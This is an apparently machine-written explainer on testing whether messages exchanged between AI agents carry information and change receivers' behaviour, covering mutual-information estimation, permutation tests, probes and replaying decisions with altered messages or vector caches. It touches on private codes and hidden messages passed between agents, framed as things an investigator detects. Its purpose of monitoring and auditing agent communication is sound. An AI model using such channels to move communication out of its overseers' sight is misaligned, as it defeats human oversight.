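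*The Naibbe Cipher* (Greshko, 2025) showed that meaningful text, once enciphered, can also have many of these properties. The cipher breaks Latin or Italian into single letters and pairs of letters, then replaces each piece with a Voynich-like word from one of several tables. Dice and playing cards supply the random choices, so a 15th-century scribe could have done it by hand. Someone with the tables can recover the original text. Greshko claims only that a cipher remains possible, not that the manuscript was made this way.

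We cannot use the statistics that both methods reproduce to determine which kind of process produced the book. Features that only one method reproduces would be more useful. An investigator with a strange machine transcript can likewise write two programs, one that copies and alters earlier messages and one that encodes real data, and look for a statistic on which their outputs differ. Copying is a particularly important alternative explanation when the messages come from language models, which tend to repeat and vary recent text in their context.

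### How far emergent languages depart from human ones

A code that works may still lack the statistical patterns of human language. People tend to use short words for common things, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-Efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (Chaabouni et al., 2019) tested whether neural networks would do the same. A sender network had to tell a receiver network which of 1,000 items it had been given, and some items came up far more often than others. The networks succeeded, but the sender used the longest messages for the most frequent items.

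The researchers traced this to the lack of any penalty for long messages and to the receiver's ability to tell long messages apart more easily. When they added a penalty for length, common items got shorter messages. An investigator who treated the law of abbreviation as a requirement for communication would therefore have rejected a code that worked.

Later experiments confirmed that such patterns depend heavily on the training setup. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) paired a "lazy" sender, penalized more for long messages as the agents improved, with an "impatient" receiver, rewarded for identifying the item early. Together, these pressures produced message lengths much like word lengths in human languages.

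Emergent languages also differ from human languages in their word boundaries. In human speech, the next sound is usually harder to predict at the end of a word than in the middle, so a program can find many word boundaries by looking for rises in uncertainty. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2023) applied this method to emergent languages in *On the Word Boundaries in Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme*. The method divided the messages into segments, but these did not behave like meaningful words. An investigator can use such segments as candidates for later tests, but shouldn't assume that each has its own meaning.

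In *Searching for the Most Human-Like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) searched for more human-like codes by adjusting the settings of a signaling game to maximize a score called XferBench. The score measures how much training on an emergent language helps a model learn human languages afterward. They found that the entropy of an emergent language helped predict its score. A high score shows that the emergent language shares useful statistical patterns with human languages, but it doesn't show what any message means.

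Agents built on language models start out with the statistics of human text, so the private color names in Baronchelli's guessing game, for example, would look normal in a frequency count.

### Choosing what to test next

Message statistics set one firm limit, since messages cannot convey more bits than their entropy. If an agent sends "OK" 99% of the time and "NO" otherwise, the entropy is about 0.08 bits per message, so 1,000 messages can carry at most about 81 bits on average. Those bits could still include an important warning, and the limit doesn't cover information in the timing or number of messages.

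Otherwise, the main use of these statistics is to help an investigator decide where to look.

| Finding | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Order is more predictable than in shuffled copies | Grammar, a fixed template, copying or a software loop | Check whether the parts that vary change with the sender's state |
| Certain sequences keep recurring | Words, catchphrases or formatting | Compare what the sender saw each time it used them |
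| Messages look random | Noise, compression or encryption | Look for a decoding program or key, and test whether replacing the messages changes what the receiver does |
| Messages hardly vary | A routine acknowledgment or an unused channel | Examine their timing, length and number |
| The statistics change suddenly | A new convention, a new task or a software update | Compare the date with changes in the system and in the agents' work |

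An investigator who tries dozens of statistics will probably find a striking pattern by chance. To guard against this, they can search for patterns in half of the conversations and test them on the other half. Each conversation should go entirely into one half, because messages within a conversation often copy each other. Otherwise, a phrase that spread through a single conversation could appear in both halves and seem to be confirmed.

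## Testing whether messages depend on what the sender knows

An investigator who has a record of what the sender saw and did can check whether its messages vary with its state.

### Measures of positive signaling

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines positive signaling as a statistical dependence between an agent's messages over an episode and either its observations or its actions over the same episode. Even a weak dependence counts, and an agent can meet the definition when no receiver uses its messages.

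The most general measure is the mutual information between the messages M and whatever state S the investigator chooses. It can be computed from counts:

I(S;M) = Σ p(s,m) log₂ [p(s,m) / (p(s) p(m))]

Here p(s,m) is the share of cases in which state s and message m occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result equals H(M) − H(M|S), the form given earlier.

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It suits messages about the agent's plans, but it can miss messages about what the agent has seen. It is also zero for any agent that always takes the same action.

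Context independence measures how closely each concept, such as a color or a number of objects, matches a single message. For each concept c, the investigator finds the message m_c that most strongly indicates it, meaning the one with the highest p(c|m). The score is the average, over all concepts, of

p(m_c|c) × p(c|m_c)

The first factor falls when the sender has several messages for one concept, and the second falls when one message stands for several concepts. The table compares this score with mutual information for senders that have two equally likely states, red and blue.

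| Sender | Mutual information (bits) | Context independence |
|---|---|---|
| One signal per state, always correct | 1 | 1 |
| One signal per state, correct 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Two interchangeable signals for red, one for blue | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0.25 |

The third sender scores lower because it uses synonyms, although its messages reveal the state perfectly. The coin-flipper scores 0.25 even though its messages carry no information, so a context independence score means little until the investigator knows what score chance alone would produce.

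A higher positive signaling score doesn't necessarily mean that agents communicate better. Weil, Ekinci and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels*, gave each of four agents a quarter of a handwritten digit and let them exchange messages before naming it. Their score divides the mutual information between messages and actions by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.66 on an unlimited channel to 0.83 on a small one that lost messages, while the agents' accuracy fell from 97% to about 92%.

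### From a log to a test

The basic test requires only a log that pairs each message with the sender's state at the time.

1. Choose the candidate states before reading the messages. For Bob, one of Facebook's negotiating bots, these might be the value of the hat, the number of balls Bob ends up with, and whether Bob is about to accept a deal.
2. Choose the features of the messages to test, such as which symbol comes first, how long the message is, or how often "i" occurs.
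3. Pair each message with what the sender knew when it sent the message, leaving out anything it learned later.
4. Calculate the mutual information.
5. Shuffle the pairing of messages and states, recalculate, and repeat this 999 times. This is a permutation test.
6. Repeat the whole calculation, with the same states and features, on conversations set aside at the start.

The first and last steps guard against chance patterns, just as splitting the conversations does for message statistics. Twenty candidate states and five features give 100 possible tests, and about five would pass at the usual 5% threshold even if the messages were noise.

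### How small samples create false information

Unrelated data almost never score exactly zero. In any finite sample, some signals happen to occur more often with some states, and the formula counts these accidents as information. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the accidents never cancel out. For N messages with k_M distinct signals and k_S states, the average score of unrelated data is roughly

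(k_M − 1)(k_S − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 1,000 messages, 50 distinct signals and 10 states, noise alone would score (49 × 9) / (2 × 1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.32 bits. An investigator who expected noise to score zero would mistake this for a weak code.

The formula is approximate. In this example, it underestimates the bias because the 1,000 messages average only two for each of the 500 possible pairs of signal and state. The actual bias is about 0.37 bits if all the signals and all the states are equally common. The formula can also overestimate the bias. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency for randomly generated messages in games of three sizes. They used natural logarithms, so their results are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

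| Actions | Possible messages | Predicted bias (nats) | Measured score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

The prediction for the largest game is about twice the measured score, possibly because the agents rarely took some of the eight actions.

Shuffling measures the bias directly because it breaks any real link between messages and states but keeps the number of messages and the frequency of each signal and state. In the example with 50 signals, nearly all the shuffled copies would score between 0.30 and 0.44 bits, so a score of 0.40 for the real data would be no evidence of a link. A score of 0.90 would be higher than those of all 999 shuffled copies, which would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times. Subtracting the shuffled average of 0.37 from 0.90 then gives a rough estimate of the true value, about 0.5 bits.

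The investigator must also decide whether to shuffle individual messages or whole conversations. Suppose an agent spends a day on billing questions and happens to pick up a catchphrase that morning. All 200 of its messages that day pair the catchphrase with billing because of a single coincidence. Shuffling individual messages would treat them as independent observations, making the coincidence look like overwhelming evidence of a link. Swapping whole conversations avoids this by keeping each sequence of messages intact and matching it with the states from another conversation.

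In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) used this kind of shuffle on agents that sent each other numbers while playing games, although they were testing the receivers' responses. They also ran the test on random numbers from outside the agents and found no link in any of the 53 tests on single-round games. This is good evidence that their method did not produce false positives.

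### Changing what the sender sees

Investigators who can rerun the sender have a stronger test. They can change one part of its input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the message changes. Lowe and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention whenever messages correlate with something in the environment.

To test Bob's messages, the investigator would restore the negotiation to the point just before a message and change only his private values. The two books, one hat and three balls must be worth 10 points in total. In one version, each book is worth 1 point, the hat 8 and the balls nothing. In the other, each book is worth 2 points, the hat nothing and each ball 2. If Bob says "i" more often in one version, the values caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

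A language model's output is partly random, so one run of each version can't show whether a difference is due to chance. The investigator might run each version 100 times, then shuffle the labels of the 200 messages to see how large a difference chance would produce. Almost any change to a model's input can alter its wording, so some runs should also include edits that don't change the state, such as listing the same items in a different order. The messages depend on the state only if changing it has an effect that these other edits do not.

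Intervention can also reveal links that don't show up in a log. For example, a sender might reverse some bits of its message according to a secret list of coin tosses. If the investigator reruns that sender with the same list and changes one bit of the message, the matching bit of the transmission changes every time.

### Long texts and vectors

Counting fails when messages hardly ever repeat. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 vectors of random decimals while it moves among 10 states. Every vector is different, so each one in the sample identifies a single state, and the estimated mutual information reaches its maximum. Weil and colleagues point out that continuous messages would get a full score on their measure for this reason, without showing anything about how the agents use them. Shuffling reveals the problem, because every shuffled copy gets the maximum score too.

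One remedy is to sort the vectors into a few groups of similar ones, without looking at the states, and treat each group as one signal. Another is to train a classifier, a program that learns to predict the state from the message, and test it on conversations it has not seen, where memorizing unique messages won't help. If it predicts the state better than classifiers trained on shuffled data, the messages depend on the state.

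A classifier that gives probabilities also provides an estimated lower bound on the mutual information between messages and states. The investigator averages −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct state in each new case, then subtracts this average from the entropy of the states. Ten equally likely states have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so if the average is 2.5 bits, the messages carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about the state. They may carry more that this classifier could not extract.

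#### Control tasks

When a classifier does well, it may have found the property in the vectors or memorized which answer goes with which item. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to distinguish these cases. Hewitt and Liang trained classifiers to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the vectors that an early language model called ELMo produced for each word. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as the classifier's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

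| Classifier | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighs and adds up the numbers in the vector) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network predicted meaningless labels almost as accurately as parts of speech, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about how the vectors are organized. For messages between agents, the investigator can create a control task by assigning a random state to each distinct signal.

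But low selectivity doesn't rule out a code. In the number strings that Lazaridou and Baroni described, 5211 means pizza only by convention, so a classifier has to memorize it as it would a random label. Predicting the state in new conversations is enough to show that the messages depend on it. Selectivity matters for the further claim that the vectors represent the property in an organized way.

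*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which control tasks gave the wrong answer. The researchers prompted a language model to do the classification itself. It scored 74.48% on random labels, less than 20 percentage points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method, but their other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. They questioned the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing relevant to a random task. The representations can identify each word, and a classifier needs only the word's identity to look up its random label.

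#### Neural estimators

A neural estimator measures mutual information by training a network to tell real pairs of message and state from shuffled ones. The easier the pairs are to tell apart, the higher the estimate. The method is useful when the state is complicated, such as an image or a long document. Older methods, which compare each data point with its nearest neighbors, tend to fail when the message and state together contain more than about ten numbers.

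Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three broad types of mutual information estimator in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* and found that each beat the others on some kinds of data. Some estimators also have an upper limit on the value they can report. InfoNCE, a popular neural estimator, trains a network to pick the true partner from a batch of candidates, so its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 128 candidates the limit is 7 bits, even if the true value is 50 bits.

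*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a procedure for checking whether an estimate is reliable. The investigator stops training when the score on held-out data peaks, because after that the network is mostly memorizing. The investigator then divides the data into two parts, three parts and so on, and makes a separate estimate from each part. If the estimates change steadily as the parts get smaller, the investigator can extend the trend to predict the result for unlimited data. If the trend bends sharply, the investigator should report that the estimate failed.

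One test of this procedure used pairs of 500-number vectors that shared 4 bits of information through 10 underlying factors. The procedure recovered nearly the correct value from 256 pairs. When the researchers spread the same 4 bits over 500 factors, about 100,000 pairs were not enough. An investigator usually won't know in advance which case applies to a channel between two networks.

#### The limit on certifying large values

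McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that nobody can certify a large value from a modest sample without making assumptions about the data. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a minimum value for the mutual information, and that this minimum is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the data are like. Then for N of at least 50, with a probability of at least 96%, the method will return no more than

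2 ln N + 5 nats

For 1,000 messages this is 18.8 nats, or about 27 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion messages.

A sample reveals little about how many different messages a sender could have produced. If a sender picks at random from 100 million messages, 1,000 picks will almost certainly all be different, just as they would be if the supply were unlimited. An investigator with only these samples cannot rule out the smaller supply, which has an entropy of about 27 bits. Since mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the investigator cannot establish that the mutual information is above about 27 bits either.

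For long texts, McAllester and Stratos suggest a way to estimate mutual information, though without a guarantee. One language model predicts each text on its own, and another predicts it with the related text available. The estimate is the first model's average error minus the second's, in bits. It came to about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, it was −2.4 and −2.6 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative figures give some idea of the method's error. An investigator could do the same with an agent's messages and the documents it had read.

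Despite the limit, an investigator can show that messages depend on the state, because this requires only evidence that the mutual information is above zero. But the limit is a reason to be suspicious of a report that a vector channel is certain to carry hundreds of bits per message.

### How the test misleads

An investigator may miss the information in a message by testing whether it depends on the wrong state. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes pairs of agents whose messages carried far more information about the sender's own state than about its partner's. Someone who tested only the partner's state could have concluded that the messages carried almost no information.

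Buscemi and colleagues had language-model agents send ten numbers before choosing whether to cooperate. In single-round games, the number that GPT-4o agents used most was always the payoff for mutual cooperation, which was 5 in one game and 4 in another. The messages therefore varied with the payoffs, but they did not always reveal what the sender would do. In the second game, the most common exchange between a cooperative agent and a selfish one occurred in 18 of 50 runs, and the cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those 18. In these runs, speaker consistency would not have detected a message that clearly reflected the rules of the game.

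Testing the wrong feature of the message has the same effect. Weil and colleagues let their agents choose how long each message would be, then set all the content to zero. These agents still did better than agents that could write their own content but had random message lengths. With four possible lengths, including silence, length alone could carry up to 2 bits.

A message can also correlate with an action because both have the same cause. Lowe and colleagues trained agents on games in which the payoffs changed every round and both players could see them. In the smallest game, speaker consistency was 0.20 nats, far above the score for random messages. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it. Speaker consistency was still 0.20 nats, even though the partner could not have learned anything from the messages.

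The correlation came from the agents' design. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its message and its action, so inputs that led to different actions tended to produce different messages. When the researchers gave the two tasks separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. The original agents meet the definition of positive signaling, since their messages predict their actions, but this is not evidence that they learned to inform each other. Changing the payoffs wouldn't show whether they did, because it would change both the message and the action.

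Some shared causes, such as position in a conversation, are easier to control for. Agents may use certain phrases at the start of a conversation, when they know least, so the phrases will correlate with ignorance even if they are just greetings. Shuffling messages only among others from the same point in a conversation controls for this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control to test classifiers that predict whether transplanting an internal vector from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a classifier could have done well just by detecting position. All 50 main classifiers still beat versions trained on labels shuffled within each position.

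Messages can also carry information only in combination. Suppose a sender's first message is A or B with equal probability. Its second message is the same letter if the state is red and the other letter if it is blue. Each message alone has zero mutual information with the state, but the two together reveal it completely.

Testing every combination of signals quickly becomes impractical. Fifty signals form 2,500 possible pairs, and with 1,000 pairs of messages and 10 states the bias formula gives about 16 bits. The states have an entropy of only 3.32 bits, so this result is impossible and the sample is far too small for counting. The investigator can instead test a few simple combinations chosen in advance, such as whether a signal repeats the one before, or train a classifier on whole conversations. The same problem arises when the information is divided among several agents. *Emergent Coordination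 in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how much better three agents together predict a group's future than the best pair of them does, and warns that small samples inflate such measures.

Finally, pooling messages from several senders can hide their individual codes. If one agent uses A for red and another uses A for blue, their combined messages may show no link with color. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, messages gave almost no benefit on average between agents from separate training runs, apparently because each run had produced its own code. The investigator should test each sender separately before combining results.

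### What a null result excludes

If the real data score no higher than the shuffled copies, the investigator can rule out a strong link between the tested features and states under the logged conditions. The messages may still carry information. For example, an agent might have a signal for emergencies, which the log could not reveal if no emergency occurred.

The strongest link the test could have missed depends on the sample. To estimate it, the investigator can take shuffled data, replace some of the messages with an invented code for the state, and increase the number of replacements until the test reliably detects the code. Even a weak link can matter, because small amounts of information add up over many messages.

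If a classifier fails to predict what the sender knows from the messages, they may still carry that information, because a more capable reader might extract it. The investigator should at least check that the same classifier can learn a simple code planted in similar messages.

The strongest evidence that a message does not depend on a state comes from rerunning the sender with different values of that state while holding its random choices fixed. Software normally makes these choices from a starting number called a seed, so reusing the seed repeats them. If changing the state never changes the message under any seed the investigator tries, the text of that message almost certainly carries no information about the state in that context. The investigator would still need to check whether the state affects when the sender sends the message, or whether it sends one at all.

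## Testing whether the receiver uses the messages

A message can reveal exactly what its sender knows and still have no effect on the agent that receives it. To test for an effect, the investigator compares what the receiver did with what it would have done after a different message. Logs may provide some evidence, but a firm result usually requires running the receiver again with the message changed.

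### Measures of positive listening

Lowe and colleagues define a receiver as showing positive listening if at least one message from another agent changes its behavior, immediately or later, compared with a blank message. This is a weak requirement, since a receiver meets it even if it reacts to only one message in a thousand or its choices shift by only a fraction of a percent.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) defines a receiver's sensitivity to a message as the number of other possible messages that would have led it to act differently. Suppose a robot can receive ten messages and stops only for "alarm". Its sensitivity to "alarm" is 9, because any of the other nine messages would have changed its action. Its sensitivity to each of the others is 1, because only "alarm" would have changed its action. This count suits short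 lists of messages and receivers that always respond to a given message in the same way. Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so they need a measure based on probabilities.

The simplest such measure is instantaneous coordination. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. Computing it requires only a log of messages and actions, but it can be high when the receiver ignores the messages and low when the receiver uses them.

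The measure can miss real listening because it ignores context. Suppose that in half of all games the best response is "left" to message A and "right" to message B, and in the other half these are swapped. A receiver that always responds correctly will go left equally often after A and B, so it will score zero. The measure can also find listening where there is none, because a shared cause can link one agent's message to another's action. Lowe and colleagues list a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, but this holds only if there is no such cause.

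Causal influence of communication avoids both problems. The investigator changes the message while keeping everything else about the receiver's situation s the same, including its memory. The influence in that situation is

CIC(s) = Σ p(m|s) Σ p(a|m,s) log₂ [p(a|m,s) / p(a|s)]

The first sum runs over messages m and the second over the receiver's actions a. The term p(a|s) is the probability of an action averaged over all the messages the sender might have sent. The investigator then averages the result over many situations.

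Suppose a receiver picks option A 70% of the time after one message and 30% of the time after another, and the two messages are equally frequent, so it picks A half the time overall. For the first message, the inner sum is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits. The second message gives the same figure, so the influence is about 0.12 bits. It helps to also report the 40-percentage-point difference in how often the receiver picks A, because 0.12 bits may sound small for a difference that large.

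Averages can also hide rare but important messages. If a sender transmits "alarm" 1% of the time, and the receiver stops only then, the average influence is only about 0.08 bits. For the alarm alone, the inner sum is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. Jaques and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents rewarded for influencing one another through messages. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and instantaneous coordination was high only in those steps.

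### Receivers that ignored informative messages

Lowe and colleagues measured causal influence in the agents whose messages predicted their own actions. In each round, two agents saw a table of the rewards each would get for every combination of actions. One agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other sent one back, and then both acted at the same time. The agents' interests partly overlapped, so each could gain from knowing what the other was about to do.

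After training, the researchers ran 1,000 new games at each of the three sizes and calculated how each possible symbol would change the receiver's action probabilities.

| Actions per agent | Score if symbols have no effect (nats) | Average score (nats) | Games within 2% of the no-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

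A receiver that ignored its messages would score zero under the formula above, but in this version of the calculation it scores the natural logarithm of the number of symbols. The smallest game had four symbols, so its baseline is about 1.386. The average of 1.408 is barely higher and therefore indicates almost no influence, though it could look impressive to someone who assumed a baseline of zero. The rewards are consistent with this, since agents in that game earned 1.43 per round with working messages and 1.42 when the researchers replaced every message with a random one throughout training.

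The messages became informative as a side effect of training. Each agent used the same layers for messages and actions, and these layers learned to group situations by the best action. Even arbitrary connections from these layers to the symbols would therefore tend to produce different symbols for different actions. The researchers confirmed this by leaving the symbol-choosing part untrained. In the smallest game, the messages still had a speaker consistency of 0.17 nats, compared with 0.20 after normal training.

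The receivers also had little to gain from these messages. When the researchers trained separate networks to predict an agent's action from what its partner could see, leaving out the message barely reduced the networks' accuracy. The reward table already contained most of the useful information.

If an investigator can inspect a simple receiver's network and finds that every connection from the message input has a weight of zero, the messages cannot affect what the receiver does. Larger weights don't prove that the receiver uses the messages. In these games, the weights on messages were about as large as those on the reward table.

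### Replaying a decision

For agents built on language models, an investigator can rerun a recorded decision with a changed message. This requires a full log and access to the same model version.

1. Choose decisions that could plausibly depend on a message, such as whether to accept an offer or which file to edit.
2. Restore everything the receiver had just before it acted, including its instructions, conversation, memory, tool results and sampling settings.
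3. Run it many times with the original message to see how much its actions vary by chance.
4. Run it equally often with each replacement message, changing nothing else.
5. Compare the actions, not the wording.
6. Repeat for many episodes, because a hundred runs of one decision are evidence about that decision only.

Each type of replacement answers a different question.

| Replacement | What a change in actions suggests | How it can mislead |
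|---|---|---|
| Delete the message | Having a message matters | The gap itself may confuse the receiver |
| Shuffle its words | Word order matters | The receiver may treat the result as an error |
| Paraphrase it | The exact wording matters | The paraphrase may lose content that the investigator didn't understand |
| Swap in a real message from another episode | The content for this episode matters | The other message may happen to fit, or may contradict something else in the context |

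Small effects take many runs to detect. An investigator needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 70% in how often the receiver takes an action, and about 1,600 for a shift from 50% to 55%. If the model's software provides the probability of each possible action, the investigator can compare those probabilities directly.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used such probabilities to replay 38,400 decisions from ten-round games in which four small language models chose A or B each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time when they could exchange one-sentence messages before each choice. The replays tested how much of this drop came from the content of the partner's latest message. The table gives the reduction in expected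 switching compared with no message, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Model | Partner's real message | Unrelated text | Unrelated text presented as the partner's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

Deleting messages alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about several of these models. Falcon was steadier with its partner's message than without it, but unrelated text steadied it just as much. The message's content did affect Granite, which switched about 10 points less with the real message than with unrelated text in the same format, even though deleting the message made almost no difference.

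### Why deletion can mislead

Neural networks can fail on input unlike anything in their training. Lowe and colleagues therefore warn that setting messages to zero may disrupt a receiver even if the messages contained no useful information. Similarly, a language model may respond to a missing reply by asking for it again, and this change in behavior doesn't depend on what the reply contained.

Swapping real messages among episodes avoids most of this problem. The receivers get the same set of messages as before, but each one now comes from a different episode. The investigator should match swapped messages for length and position in the conversation. The investigator should also check that each new message calls for a different action from the original, because otherwise a receiver that follows every message could appear to ignore them.

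Another option is to train one set of agents with a channel and a second set without one, then compare their performance. Lowe and colleagues recommend this for measuring how much a channel helps, because neither set faces input unlike what it saw in training. It requires extra training, and agents without a channel may learn another way to coordinate.

### Delayed effects and repeated messages

A receiver may use a message long after it arrives. Messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 percentage points across whole games, but removing only the latest message had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the larger effect came from earlier messages, the agent's own messages or a combination of these.

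Repetition can hide the receiver's use of a message. If an agent writes "meet at the north gate" three times, deleting one copy will change nothing, because the receiver can still read the other two. The investigator has to replace every copy at once, including any that the receiver quoted in a reply or saved in its notes.

To test for delayed effects, the investigator can restore the agents to a point before the first relevant message, replace the sender's messages from then on, and run the episode to its end. This captures effects that build up over time, but random differences build up too, so it takes more runs than replaying a single decision. The receiver may also still get the original information from other agents that heard it. Measures that cover only the next step miss messages that take several symbols to deliver and affect the receiver only once they are complete, a weakness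 Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in instantaneous coordination.

Opposite effects in different situations can also cancel out when averaged. Lorè and colleagues replaced messages about mutual benefit with messages about self-interest. This changed Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points in one direction if its partner had last chosen A, and by 24.3 points in the opposite direction if its partner had last chosen B. An average over both situations would have hidden much of the response.

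### Vectors passed between models

Investigators can run the same tests on vectors without translating them. They need access to the point where the sender's vectors enter the receiver, so they can replace the vectors without changing anything else.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, trained pairs of language models on simulated household tasks. The sender wrote a plan, and the receiver got the internal vectors the sender computed while writing it instead of the words. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two receivers completed with different inputs. Familiar tasks resembled those in training.

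| Input to the receiver | Larger model, familiar tasks | Larger model, new tasks | Smaller model, familiar tasks | Smaller model, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors for this task | 70.5 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| No vectors | 62.1 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Vectors from another task | 61.4 | 61.9 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| Random vectors with the same average and correlations | 65.7 | 64.9 | 44.5 | 34.3 |
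| Real vectors, randomly rotated | 57.9 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 52.0 |

Both receivers did worse with vectors from another task, which is good evidence that the receivers used task-specific content. The random controls are harder to interpret. On new tasks, the larger model did almost as well with random vectors as with the right ones. If the average of a set of vectors helps identify the task, these "random" vectors still carried information. The smaller model did much worse with random vectors than with none, which suggests that the abnormal input disrupted it.

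Du and colleagues rewarded the receiver for responding differently to matching and mismatched vectors, so a change in its output after a swap is partly a result of that training. Its success at the tasks is more informative. They also trained a separate model that never received a plan, and it completed 65.7% of familiar tasks. Compared with that model, the vectors' advantage was about 5 points, whereas removing them from a trained receiver would suggest 8 points.

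Vectors can contain much information that makes no difference to the receiver. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared text with two vector channels, one of which kept only a small set of active features from the sender's internal state. A classifier identified the concept under discussion with 99.4% accuracy from these features and 80.4% from text. Converting the internal state to text and back destroyed 88% of the features. But when agents used the channels for tasks involving concepts in different languages, vectors did as well as text but never better, and adding vectors to text didn't help. Wenzel concluded that the lost features mostly encoded surface form. The classifier results are evidence of positive signaling, but only the task results are evidence about what receivers used.

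A small overall effect can be the sum of two larger effects that oppose each other. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested LatentMAS, a system in which one language model passes its cache, the internal record it builds up as it reads and writes, to the next. On 100 school math problems, receiving the cache lowered a small model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point. A cache from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, so the process of receiving a cache did harm, but the content of the right cache recovered 5.17 of those points.

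Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate its own cache using the same amount of computation. The receiver did about as well with its own cache as with the sender's. The content of the cache mattered, but there was no clear evidence that the receiver benefited from having a second agent produce it.

Changing one fact is more informative than swapping the whole message, because the investigator can predict the receiver's new answer. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a table of codes and another the name of the entry to look up. When they changed that entry's code in the first agent's table, the vectors it sent led the second agent to answer with the new code every time. The experiment shows that vectors can convey a fact. Because the researchers had trained the channel for this task, it doesn't show that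 agents will invent such an encoding unprompted.

Accuracy also depended on when the agents exchanged vectors. The lookup required a question and a reply, and accuracy fell from 100% to 10.8% when the agents could exchange vectors only once, just before answering. On science questions for which each agent held one of two necessary facts, a single late exchange gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for four earlier ones. A replacement vector therefore has to arrive at the same moment as the original.

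### When the receiver does not need the message

A receiver that can solve a problem alone may ignore a message it could use. To distinguish ignoring a message from being unable to use it, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, created questions that the receiver could not answer without help. The sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented code word. The receiver saw one code word and had to pick the matching name. When they put the pairs in the receiver's written instructions, it was almost always right. They then tested three systems that pass caches between models.

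| System | What it passes | Accuracy with the right cache | Accuracy with a cache from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | Selected layers of the cache | 32% | 23% |
| C2C | A cache converted for a different model | 23% | 23% |

With the cache from another question, LatentMAS scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the receiver followed the cache, choosing the other question's answer about 64% of the time. KVComm conveyed some of the information, and C2C conveyed none that the test could detect. A deletion test would have been misleading for C2C, because replacing its cache with zeros cut accuracy from 23% to 6% even though the real cache had not helped the receiver find the answer.

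On ordinary test questions, the right LatentMAS cache had almost no advantage over one from a different question. A mid-sized model solved 93.68% of school math problems with either cache. On medical exam questions, its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points with the wrong cache, compared with 14.7 points with a cache of zeros.

A difference near zero can also come from a sample that is too small. To address this, Cheng and colleagues chose a margin in advance and tested whether the effect of swapping caches was smaller than that margin. They used 2.8 percentage points, the average gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported over a text-based version. The effect was smaller than the margin for three sizes of one model family. For a model from another family, they found no advantage but could not rule out an advantage of 2.8 points.

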